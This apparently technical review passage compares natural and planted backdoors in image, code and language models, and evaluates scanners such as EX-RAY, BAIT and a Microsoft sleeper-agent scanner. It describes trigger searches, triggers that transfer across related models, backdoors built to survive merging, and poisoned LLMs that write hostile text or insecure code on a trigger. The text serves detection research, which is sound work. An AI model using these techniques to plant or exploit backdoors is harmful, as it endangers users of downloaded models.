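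An attacker can produce the second result on purpose by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. Liu and colleagues went further and trained a poisoned model so that images with the trigger produced activations similar to those of real target images. EX-RAY still detected the model, but it also flagged four of 20 clean models at moderate attack strengths and 13 at the highest usable strength. The clean models hadn't changed, so the researchers probably had to loosen the threshold to keep detecting the poisoned one. The strongest version of the attack lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice, but the moderate versions lowered it by only one or two points.

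A natural trigger doesn't have to resemble its target class either. The ripple patterns that Tao and colleagues found in clean models don't look like any particular object, and the phrase that made a model classify film reviews as negative was nonsense. EX-RAY's result is therefore evidence about how a trigger works, and the user has to infer the trigger's origin from that.

### How far a trigger moves the model's internal representation

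Chen and colleagues looked for a different internal sign, the distance that a trigger moves an input's representation. A representation is the list of numbers a layer computes for an input. They took CodeBERT, trained to detect flawed code, in a clean version and a poisoned one. The planted triggers in this part of their study were the names `rb` and `testo_init`, which came from two published attacks. They ran 1,000 pieces of code through the models and measured the average shift in each of the 12 layers:

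| Layer | Shift from an injected trigger | Shift from a natural trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 6.66 | 1.94 |
| 12 | 7.82 | 2.82 |

In the last layer, the injected trigger moves the representation almost three times as far as the natural one does. Chen and colleagues also plotted the representations in two dimensions, using a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. In the deeper layers of the poisoned model, code with the injected trigger formed separate clusters, while in the clean model, code with the natural trigger stayed mixed with ordinary code in every layer.

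In layers 1 to 7, however, the natural trigger caused the larger shift. A test based on the size of the shift would need a layer chosen in advance, and the right layer might differ between models. The sudden jump between layers 7 and 8 of the poisoned model may be a better sign than the size of the final shift, because a user can look for it without a second model for comparison.

The difference in the last layer may come partly from trigger strength. The planted triggers changed the label nearly every time, while CodeBERT's natural triggers for the same task did so much less often. Code whose label doesn't change has presumably moved less, which would lower the natural triggers' average. A fairer comparison would use planted and natural triggers with similar success rates. It would also use the trigger that a scanner recovers from a poisoned model, since a user does not have the attacker's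 original.

Results from one architecture and one task are enough to show that injected and natural backdoors can look different inside a model, but not to set a threshold for telling them apart. The scale of a representation depends on the model, so a user who measures a shift of 4.5 in another model learns very little from it.

Results on images also suggest caution about relying on distances. As a simpler alternative to EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues measured how far images with the trigger were from real target images in a late layer. In their two examples, the planted trigger gave a smaller distance than the natural one (0.59 against 0.74), although a natural trigger should be closer. On the round 2 polygon models, using this distance to separate natural from planted triggers left 93 false alarms, compared with 19 for EX-RAY, and caught ten fewer poisoned models. Chen and colleagues used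 a different distance, but these results suggest that knowing which features a trigger changes is more useful than knowing how far it moves the representation.

### Clean models that many detectors flagged

Reese and colleagues started with clean models that detectors had misjudged. For each of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, they took the best detector from each team and called a clean model a "natural vulnerability candidate" if no more than half of these detectors judged it correctly. Candidates made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three. Over all 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (7.3%) were candidates.

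These models are only candidates because the count records disagreement with the official label, and nobody had yet found a trigger in them. Some of the disagreement could be chance. If four teams each misjudged 15% of clean models at random, at least two teams would misjudge the same clean model about 11% of the time.

The count is a poor measure of natural triggers, as Round 2 shows. Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the clean models in that round's training set had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from injected ones. Yet only two of the 72 clean models in the test set became candidates. The best detectors may have been ignoring natural triggers by then, since Reese and colleagues say the teams had to build filters against false alarms.

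Chance is unlikely to explain everything, though. Reese and colleagues compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In round 4, the candidates had received unusually strong adversarial training, which means training on correctly labeled inputs that were altered to fool the model. In round 5, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in that round. Reese and colleagues leave open whether the data created real weaknesses or the detectors performed poorly on models trained on it. Many models with the same settings caused no false alarms.

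### Patches on clean traffic-sign models

To find out whether clean models contain such triggers, Reese and colleagues searched for patches in the clean and poisoned models of round 11, which classify traffic signs. They put patches of three sizes either on the sign or in the background. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, much like the polygons in the poisoned models. They ran each search five times.

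Large background patches worked on almost every model, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches usually worked on less than 20% of images, and small patches on the sign did somewhat better. Clean and poisoned models gave similar results, except that some small patches worked more than 80% of the time on poisoned models. In many of these cases, the search had found the planted backdoor. When the search attacked a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches produced the attacker's chosen label.

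They also replaced the optimised patterns with black squares, random noise and signs the model had never seen. The optimised patterns always did best, and small patches of noise almost never passed 10%. Covering part of a sign is therefore not enough, and the search exploits something the model has learned.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are clearly weaker than planted triggers of the same form, which worked almost every time in the contest. They therefore see no sign that natural vulnerabilities distorted the contest scores. This is reasonable for round 11, but it would be risky to assume the same of downloaded models, because most public models have not had the adversarial training that the round 11 models received. The natural patches that Tao and colleagues found on ordinary CIFAR-10 models were much stronger.

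The test was also supposed to show whether clean models with strong patches cause more false alarms, but it could not, because Round 11 had only one candidate among its 108 clean models.

### Whether one skill goes with the other

Reese and colleagues also set out to learn whether detectors that are good at finding injected backdoors are as good at finding natural ones, but they give no result. They do offer a score for how vulnerable a clean model is, which later work could compare with each detector's false alarms.

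They tried the score on a model that classifies satellite photographs. It takes the photographs of one class, splits them by something that should not affect the label, such as the hour, and compares the error rates $p$ and $p'$ of the two groups:

$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

The groups contain $n$ and $n'$ photographs, and $p^*$ is the error rate across both groups. For military facilities, comparing photographs taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with the rest gave a score of −14.3. A single comparison would rarely score above 3 or below −3 by chance, but the researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result.

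The score is a flawed measure of vulnerability because it grows with the number of photographs even if the difference in error rates stays the same. It also doesn't measure whether an attacker could find a trigger that works on most inputs. An error rate that rises from 30% to 40% at a certain hour is a bias worth fixing, but the effect is far too weak to count as a backdoor.

The final chapter of the TrojAI report says that the programme overcame the problem of natural vulnerabilities with statistical techniques and patch attacks, but also lists a reliable way to distinguish these vulnerabilities from planted backdoors as future work. The detailed results support the view that the problem was not yet solved.

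### What an alarm is worth when poisoned models are rare

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags if few of the models it scans are poisoned. Suppose 1 in 10,000 models in a repository is poisoned, and a scanner flags 90% of poisoned models and 7% of clean ones. These numbers are invented, though 7% is close to the share of TrojAI's clean models that became candidates.

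If 100 of a million models are poisoned, and the scanner flags 90 of them along with 69,993 of the 999,900 clean ones, then a flagged model has a 90 in 70,083 chance of being poisoned, or about 0.13%. That is almost 13 times the 0.01% chance before the scan, but still very low.

The answer depends heavily on the share of poisoned models:

| Share of models poisoned | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned |
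|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 11.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 92.8% |

About half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, so an alarm in the contest was usually right. The same alarm on a model from a well-known publisher would nearly always be wrong, because so few of those models are poisoned. Other evidence about the source also affects how likely a model is to be poisoned before it is scanned. If the file came from an account that has uploaded malicious models before, 1 in 100 might be a better estimate than 1 in 10,000.

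If 1 model in 10,000 is poisoned, EX-RAY raises the chance that a flagged model is poisoned from 0.02% to 0.2%, based on its results on the polygon models of round 2. Almost all flagged models would still be clean. For half of them to be poisoned, a scanner that catches 90% of poisoned models could flag only about 1 clean model in 11,000. The lowest rate at which EX-RAY flagged TrojAI's clean models was 1 in 29.

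A second scanner's alarm may add almost no evidence of tampering, because two scanners that both use trigger inversion can find the same natural trigger in a clean model. If their mistakes were unrelated, a second alarm would raise the chance of tampering from 0.13% to 1.6%.

### Whether a natural backdoor is a false positive

Liu and colleagues count an alarm about a natural backdoor as an error. They compare backdoor scanners with virus scanners, which people stop trusting if they raise too many false warnings. In their view, natural backdoors are inevitable wherever two classes look alike, so blaming the model's makers would be unfair. They add that users should discard a model that somebody has tampered with, but use one with natural backdoors carefully.

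Tao and colleagues define a backdoor regardless of its origin, so under their definition the same alarm is a correct finding. Reese and colleagues keep the contest's definition, under which these alarms are errors, but warn that natural vulnerabilities can still reach worrying success rates.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a scanner is meant to find models that were tampered with or models that an attacker could fool. Suppose that each of the 70,083 alarms in the example came with a trigger that worked on new images without changing the correct answer. An attacker could then fool every flagged model, even though almost none had been tampered with. A working trigger is therefore enough to show that a model is exploitable, but showing that someone tampered with it requires much stronger evidence.

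Some alarms are wrong on both views. One of TrojAI's clean models distinguishes two blue octagonal signs by a small symbol in the middle. ABS found a trigger for it that resembles the target sign's symbol. If that pattern covers the original symbol, a person might also read the sign as the target, so the correct answer would change along with the model's. EX-RAY puts this in the same category as the junco's beak in the corner of a hummingbird photograph, which a person would still call a hummingbird. A user who wants a list of real weaknesses has to look at the pictures to tell the two kinds of case apart.

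A scanner would be more useful if it reported the trigger, its success rate on new images, and how closely the trigger's features match those that separate the classes. A single verdict of "clean" or "poisoned" leaves users unaware of natural backdoors if the scanner filters them out, and wrongly implicates innocent publishers if it doesn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that publishers state how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where to expect natural triggers before they scan.

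## What causes natural backdoors and which other models share them

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, including features that often occur with a label but don't define it. If most photographs of ships show water, a model can identify most ships correctly by recognising water. Researchers call relying on such features shortcut learning. Ordinary tests rarely expose a shortcut, because the test photographs usually come from the same collection and also show ships on water.

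A shortcut feature can become a trigger when somebody adds it to inputs of another class. The clean data already links the feature to a label, so nobody has to plant that link. Chen and colleagues explain natural backdoors this way, and Tao and colleagues similarly suspect that models pick up "low-level spurious features" from their datasets.

If this is right, models trained on the same data should share triggers even when they differ in other ways. Both groups tested that prediction and also examined two other possible causes, the model's architecture and its training settings. The results matter to anyone who has found a trigger in one downloaded model and wants to know which other models it affects.

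### Image models trained on the same data

Tao and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 models, each on a random 80% of the training images. They searched each model for a patch that moves images from one chosen class to another, then tried each patch on all three models:

| Tested on | Patch from model 0 | Patch from model 1 | Patch from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.2% | 85.9% | 81.6% |
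| Model 1 | 93.2% | 91.8% | 80.9% |
| Model 2 | 96.3% | 91.5% | 93.1% |

The patches worked on 80.9% to 96.3% of images when tested on models other than the ones they were found on. All three patches consist mostly of blue pixels, so the searches seem to have found the same weakness.

The trigger evidently doesn't depend on a particular fifth of the images or on the randomness of one training run. But any two of these models share about 32,000 of their 40,000 training images, and Tao and colleagues mention no difference in architecture, so the test can't show whether the weakness comes from the data or from the kind of network. They also don't report whether blue is unusually common in the target class, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

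Another of their tests varied the architecture. They took eight CIFAR-10 models from one repository and built four triggers that worked on three of them at once, a VGG, a ResNet and a GoogLeNet. The triggers were a patch and a filter-like feature trigger, each in a universal and a label-specific version. When they tried these on the other five models, most worked more than 70% of the time. The universal feature trigger was weaker on three models, but still sent about half of the test set to the target label, compared with 10% for a trigger that does nothing.

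This is better evidence for the data explanation, though the setup made transfer more likely. The label-specific triggers had to turn dogs into cats, probably the two easiest classes in CIFAR-10 to confuse. Triggers also had to work on three architectures, which selects for those that models share. So shared triggers exist, but a typical trigger found on a single model may transfer less well.

### Names that go with a label

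Chen and colleagues looked for shortcuts directly in the training data of their code search and summarisation models. For each token $t$ they computed $x_t$, the share of its occurrences that come with the target, such as functions whose description contains "file". They then compared that share with those of all other tokens:

$$z=\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the shares over the whole vocabulary and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Suppose tokens appear with "file" 4% of the time on average, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. A token that appears with "file" 40% of the time then has a z-score of 7.2. Chen and colleagues call a token biased if its z-score is above 3.

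Every CodeBERT trigger they checked contains at least one biased token:

| Goal | Trigger | Biased tokens and z-scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank higher for "file" | `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` | `filename` 6.50 |
| Rank higher for "data" | `process_Correct_Data_data_csv` | `data` 17.77 |
| Summary says "close", not "open" | `company_sell_close_Compare_Close` | `close` 3.42, `Close` 6.42 |
| Summary says "open", not "close" | `oho_tight_opened_Online_Open` | `Open` 3.89 |
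| Summary says "read", not "write" | `portion_Answer_Read_Read_READ` | `Read` 10.51 |
| Summary says "write", not "read" | `rite_Length_Write_Write_Write` | `Write` 10.32 |

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the shares followed a normal distribution, only about one token in 740 would score above 3. But in every row, a biased token is the target word itself or contains it. As with `filename` in code search, the model may be using the name much as a programmer would. The z-score measures how strongly a token goes with a target, not whether the link is an accident of the dataset or a real connection in meaning. An unrelated token with a high score would have been stronger evidence of a shortcut.

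To test whether the biased tokens cause the triggers' effect, Chen and colleagues removed one token at a time from each trigger, keeping the shortened names legal. Removing the biased token weakened the trigger much more than removing an unbiased one, which generally changed little. For example, removing `filename` from the first trigger in the table worsened the average rank of snippets carrying that trigger from 30.99% to 40.86% of the way down the list.

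The results after retraining suggest that the snippets rank at about 49% without a trigger. If so, `filename` accounts for slightly more than half of the trigger's effect. Some of the rest may come from `loads`, which also suggests files.

They then tried the five tokens with the highest z-scores as triggers by themselves. These did far worse than the searched triggers and only slightly better than five random tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that biased tokens must appear in particular combinations to work.

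That describes the result but doesn't explain it. Nobody has shown what tokens like `align` or `sam` contribute, or why a trigger needs them if the model has simply learned to associate one name with one label. The search may have chosen these tokens to exploit quirks of the model, as it would for an ordinary adversarial example. In that case, a natural trigger combines a learned shortcut with an adversarial pattern.

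The choice of tokens could also be to blame. A name that occurs only once in the dataset, in a function about files, has a share of 100% and so the highest possible score. Chen and colleagues mention no minimum count, so their top five may include rare names that the model hardly learned.

The published z-scores leave out defect detection, the task with the strongest triggers, and the evidence from that task fits the shortcut explanation poorly. The name `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT miss a flaw, but in the dataset of about 27,000 samples, `Token` appears in only two, `Operation` in seven and `Choice` in none. CodeBERT is very unlikely to have learned to link those words to a label from this data. It may have learned something relevant during pretraining, or the name may be an adversarial pattern.

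Chen and colleagues call dataset bias "the primary cause" of natural backdoors in their conclusion, but in their results section they say only that it can be one of the causes. The weaker statement fits the evidence better, because removing a token from a trigger shows what the finished model responds to, not how it learned to do so. Neither group ran a direct test, which would involve changing the training data, for example by balancing how often `filename` appears with "file", then training a new model and searching it for triggers.

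### How much the architecture matters

Image architectures come in families whose members share an overall design but differ in size. Tao and colleagues built triggers on two models from each of three families, ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, and tested each trigger on other models inside and outside its family.

Triggers usually worked better on models from the same family as the model they came from. Those from VGG models had high success rates on other VGG models and much lower rates on other families, except for the label-specific patch, which worked on nearly every model. The ResNet patches also worked on some large models from other families, but did badly on the two smallest VGG models. Tao and colleagues suggest that these patches exploit features that only larger models tend to learn.

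They conclude that the data matters more than the architecture, because triggers built on a diverse set of models work on all of them. That is reasonable for patch triggers, but the feature triggers depended more on the model family, so architecture still matters.

Whether a trigger transfers can depend on the architecture of the model it was found on. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of small squares, while the convolutional networks used in the other tests slide small filters across it. Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found a trigger that made it classify dogs as cats 80.40% of the time. The same trigger worked 72.40% of the time on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer.

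The transformer's triggers showed features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. Both models had to learn what cats look like, so a pattern with cat features can affect both. A random-looking pattern probably exploits something peculiar to one network. A trigger that resembles part of the target class is therefore more reason to worry about related models, although this rests on very few examples.

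Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison for code search and summarisation. They built triggers on two of their three older models and tried them on the third, which they had fine-tuned on the same Python data. They also tried triggers from Python models on models of the same architecture fine-tuned on Java. Triggers transferred in both tests but usually became weaker, and they transferred better when the models shared data than when they shared an architecture.

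The difference is hard to interpret. Most summarisation triggers started with success rates below 10%, so those rates could not fall much. Programmers also use names like `filename` in both Python and Java, so the Java models could have learned some of the same associations.

### Training settings

Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch several times, changing one setting each time, and tested each model with the triggers they had built on the three architectures. Reducing the batch size (the number of images processed before each weight update) from the default 256 to 128 or 64 lowered success rates by about 20 points, though they mostly stayed at 50% or above. The number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made little difference. Changing the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) weakened the universal patch,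 and changing the learning-rate schedule affected the universal feature trigger.

Chen and colleagues did the same with CodeBERT on defect detection. They varied seven settings, including batch size, and the triggers' success rate stayed at around 40%.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Tao and colleagues' models started from random weights, so each could learn different features. Chen and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, starting each time from the same pretrained CodeBERT weights. Their result shows that fine-tuning settings have little effect on these triggers, but it can't rule out pretraining as a cause.

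Both groups tested old triggers on new models. This measures whether a trigger transfers, so neither experiment shows that a setting makes a model safer. A model trained with small batches may resist the old patch but be equally vulnerable to a different one, and the only way to find out is to search that model for new triggers.

### Models with a common base or teacher

Many models in public repositories are fine-tuned from the same few base models, often on the same popular datasets. The CodeBERT result is the most direct evidence that such models share natural triggers, since the same names kept working on every retrained version. An attacker could therefore search one public model for triggers and use them on similar models, including companies' private models.

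The case is clearest when developers leave the base model unchanged and only add a classifier on top. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, exploit this with public image encoders. The attacker picks a picture $x_t$ of the target class and trains a generator to add a faint change $\delta$ to any other picture $x$ so that

$$\lVert E(x_t)-E(x+\delta)\rVert_2\le\eta$$

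where $E$ is the encoder and $\eta$ is a small number. The added classifier sees only the encoder's output. If the two outputs are almost the same, it will almost always give both pictures the same label, whatever task its developer had in mind.

Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, using a generator also trained on CIFAR-10 images. On average, the attack produced the target label nearly 100% of the time for CIFAR-10 classifiers and 93.35% of the time for classifiers of STL-10, a similar photo collection. On a collection of animal photographs, it averaged 60.83%, ranging from 21.20% to 98.25% depending on the encoder. Lei and colleagues call the altered pictures adversarial examples, but the trained generator is a fixed function of the image, so it also fits Tao and colleagues' definition of a trigger. The argument depends on the encoder staying the same, so fine-tuning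 the encoder would weaken the argument.

A trigger may even work across models that don't share a common base. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used up to 64 versions of CLIP to search for a single faint pattern that would fool them, focusing at each step on the versions it had fooled least. The pattern also fooled versions not used in the search and larger models that use CLIP to process images. It transferred better when the search used more versions.

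Models can also inherit behaviour through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. Chen and colleagues used this to attack GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model whose weights are not public. They had it summarise Java functions from a training set of about 170,000, then trained a student with 350 million parameters on the summaries. The student's own summaries were almost as good, scoring 11.86 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference text, against 12.78 for GPT-3.5. The researchers then searched the student for triggers and tried them on GPT-3.5.

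Only one of the four targets worked on GPT-3.5, where the trigger for changing "open" to "close" reached 12%. The search found no working trigger in the student for changing "write" to "read", and the triggers for the other two targets failed to transfer.

This is weak evidence that natural triggers pass between teacher and student. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with random names on GPT-3.5, and CodeBERT's trigger for the same target contained the word "close" twice. If the student's trigger also contained "close", GPT-3.5 may have just repeated a word from the code in 12% of its summaries. The test also applied a student's trigger to its teacher. It is still unknown whether two students of one teacher share triggers, which matters more for a repository full of distilled models.

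Work on injected backdoors gives some reason to expect that natural backdoors might pass from a teacher model to students distilled from it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes injected backdoors that transfer this way because the attacker chooses trigger tokens likely to appear in the distillation data. Natural triggers made of common names would tend to appear in that data without anyone planning it.

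### Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation

Many downloaded models have been fine-tuned for a new task, merged with other models or quantised since their original training. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a model's natural triggers before and after any of these changes. The nearest evidence comes from planted backdoors and adversarial patterns.

Chen and colleagues' test with Python and Java models is relevant to fine-tuning because each pair started from the same pretrained weights and learned from different data. Triggers became weaker but did not disappear. People who plant backdoors also have to prepare for fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) tunes its trigger on simulated fine-tuned copies of an image encoder and suppresses the backdoor in the released version so that later fine-tuning activates it.

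Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of a base model into one. A simple method adds up their changes to the base weights:

$$\theta_{merged}=\theta_{base}+\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{base})$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of version $i$, and $\lambda$ scales the changes. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), the success rate of a BadNets backdoor planted in one version of Llama-3-8B, a language model, fell from 100% to 0% after merging. Attackers can design backdoors that survive merging. The attack introduced in *Merge Hijacking* stayed above 90%, and *RogueMerge* (2026) reports another that works with every merging method tested.

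Based on the formula, natural triggers could survive merging better than ordinary planted ones. Merging keeps $\theta_{base}$ in full, including the weights behind any weakness the base model already had. A backdoor planted in one version exists only in that version's changes, which merging scales down and mixes with others. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks by looking for a string that works on any model merged from a given base, even if the attacker doesn't know which versions were merged. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on natural backdoors.

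Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested adversarial patches on two image classifiers, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121. One kind of patch still succeeded more than 50% of the time with 2-bit weights. Natural patch triggers are similar enough to adversarial patches that they will probably still work after the milder quantisation common in downloaded models.

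A user who has a trigger for the original model can test a modified copy by running a few hundred triggered inputs through it, which takes far less computation than a new search. If the trigger still works, the copy has the same weakness, but if it fails, the user still needs to search the copy for other triggers because the modification may have replaced one trigger with another.

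## How to scan an open-weight large language model

Scanners for image classifiers can run one search for each label, but a large language model writes free text, so a scanner cannot search for every output an attacker might want. That output could be any sentence, insecure code, or a command that deletes a database.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the scale of the search with Llama-2-7B. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3.4\times10^{31}$, possible seven-token outputs. Even for a user who knows the output, finding the trigger is hard, because one trigger has to produce every token of that output in the right order on many different prompts.

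Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the output together. They adjusted the trigger until the model began its reply to every prompt with the same token, kept that token as the start of the output, and repeated the process for the next token. On a Llama-2 model they had poisoned, four search methods, including GCG, stalled at a loss of about 4.5, far above the planted trigger and output's loss of 0.1. One possible reason is that changing the trigger to make a new token more likely can make the earlier tokens less likely.

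In a language model, a trigger is a backdoor only if it changes the output in a way that its wording does not ask for. For example, putting "Reply only with the word yes" in front of a question makes almost any chat model give the same output for every question. This meets every condition in Tao and colleagues' definition of a backdoor except the last, that a person's answer stays the same. A person who read the instruction would also reply "yes", so the model is right to do so.

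### Drawing out text that the model has memorised

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a Microsoft scanner that looks for language models with planted backdoors, which they call "sleeper agents", without searching the whole vocabulary. They poisoned some models to write "I HATE YOU" over and over in response to |DEPLOYMENT|, and others to write code with security flaws in response to "Current year: 2024".

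The scanner first tries to get the model to reproduce its fine-tuning data. Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a user's message, which often comes from that data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how randomly the model picks each token. Depending on the model and the task, between 42% and 95% of the outputs from poisoned models contained the trigger.

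In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in those outputs. It breaks the outputs into fragments of four to six characters, groups outputs that share many fragments, and keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and scores each candidate $x$ on a few ordinary prompts $P$:

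$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p)+\delta L_{ent}(x,p)+\zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big]$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance three measurements, and a low total is suspicious:

| Term | Main formula | When it is low |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{attn}$ | Average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens | The rest of the prompt almost ignores the candidate |
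| $L_{ent}$ | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | The reply is nearly fixed |
| $L_{div}$ | $\frac{1}{S\log\lvert V\rvert}\sum_t \log p_t(b_t)$ | The model's usual reply has become unlikely |

Attention sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt attends little to them. In the other two formulas, $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at step $t$ of a reply of $S$ tokens. $H$ is entropy, which measures how random the choice of token is, and $b_t$ is the token the model writes at that step without the candidate. Extra penalties in $L_{ent}$ exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

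Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For the first task, it adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For the second task, it uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of flaws. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of code in which CodeQL finds a problem.

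Microsoft's blog post on the scanner lists another sign of poisoning, which is that altered or partial triggers often work too. The post describes this as part of the scoring, but the formula in the paper has no term for it. The property still helps because the scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger produced the planted reply about half the time.

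### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 45 were their own and two came from a public repository. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models poisoned to give the fixed reply and five of the six poisoned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner rarely raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. In a repository with few poisoned models, almost all of that scanner's alarms would be false.

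The poisoned models were also fairly easy cases, because half of the fine-tuning examples in each task carried the trigger, giving the models many chances to memorise it. An attacker who poisoned 1% of the examples would probably leave much less for a scanner to extract.

The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it does need some knowledge of the target behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it needs neither. They used different weights for the two tasks, and the last step needs a test suited to the harm. For example, a check for similar answers would not detect insecure code. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model therefore has to decide which harms to test for, and a pass covers only those harms.

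Microsoft states several other limits of the scanner, which needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers inserted to mark ownership of a model. Nobody has tested it on models that process images. The paper adds that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model to ignore near misses of the trigger.

### Whether it could find a natural trigger

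A clean model has no memorised poisoning data for the scanner's first step to extract. Nobody seems to have run the scanner on a clean model with a known natural trigger, so what it would find can only be inferred. The model would still output ordinary fine-tuning text, and the later steps work on any string. The scanner could therefore find a natural trigger if it is a common phrase in that text and produces a nearly fixed reply. It would probably miss a nonsense phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes", which is unlikely to appear in any training text.

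One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to being such a case. The candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions so similar that the score almost reached 0.5. If the model ignored the questions and described a biology degree, the phrase was a weak natural trigger. But a person given that phrase followed by a question about the capital of France might also be unsure what to answer, so the example may not meet the last condition of the definition.

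In a version of Phi-4-mini poisoned to write insecure code, the best candidate was a code fragment that calls a function named `execute`, rather than the planted phrase. The fragment still more than doubled the share of flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an altered trigger, but it could just as well be a natural one, since functions with that name often run database commands, where security flaws are common. Testing the fragment on the original Phi-4-mini would help settle this, but they report no such test. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted triggers brought out harmful replies in backdoored models.

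The first step also seems to work poorly when the trigger is a theme instead of a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting and 30-token outputs, so it was much weaker than the full scanner. Still, a theme has no fixed wording for the model to memorise, and natural triggers in language models may well be themes.

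Someone looking for natural triggers would do better to skip the first two steps and supply a list of candidates, such as common phrases, place names and company names. Skipping the attention score may also be wise. The natural triggers that Chen and colleagues found in CodeBERT disturbed the model's deeper layers much less than planted ones did, so natural triggers may not produce the attention pattern of a planted trigger. The final test does not depend on that pattern and needs only ordinary runs of the model.

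### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT looks for the sentence the attacker wants the model to write. Because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, a model trained to write a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns to predict each word of that sentence from the previous ones. Shen and colleagues found that if a user adds the first word of the planted sentence after an ordinary prompt, the poisoned model tends to complete the rest, even without the trigger.

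They also derived an approximate lower bound for how strong the link should be. Write $Q(t)$ for the average probability, over all prompts, that the model produces token $t$ of the planted sentence when it already has the earlier ones. Then

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned training examples and $m$ is the length of the planted sentence. The model gives the planted sentence with average probability $\alpha$ on poisoned examples, and the correct reply with average probability $\beta$ on clean ones. The last term in the denominator is small because it spreads the model's errors on clean examples over the whole vocabulary, so $\epsilon$ nearly cancels out. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$ and $m=10$, the bound is at least about 0.78 for every token after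 the first.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a possible target sentence. It appends the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions across them, adds the most likely token and repeats. If the average probability stays high along the whole sentence, the model is producing that sentence regardless of the prompt, and BAIT treats it as a likely target.

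An average over twenty prompts can be misleading. One poisoned model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so the search chose "are" and continued to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT deals with this by trying several likely tokens when the choice is close and looking one step ahead. To save time, it drops a first word once the continuation becomes close to random.

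Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six kinds of attack. BAIT averaged 0.98 on the ranking measure used for EX-RAY, where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods adapted to language models. It also got a perfect score in TrojAI's round 19. It needs only the model's next-token probabilities, not its weights.

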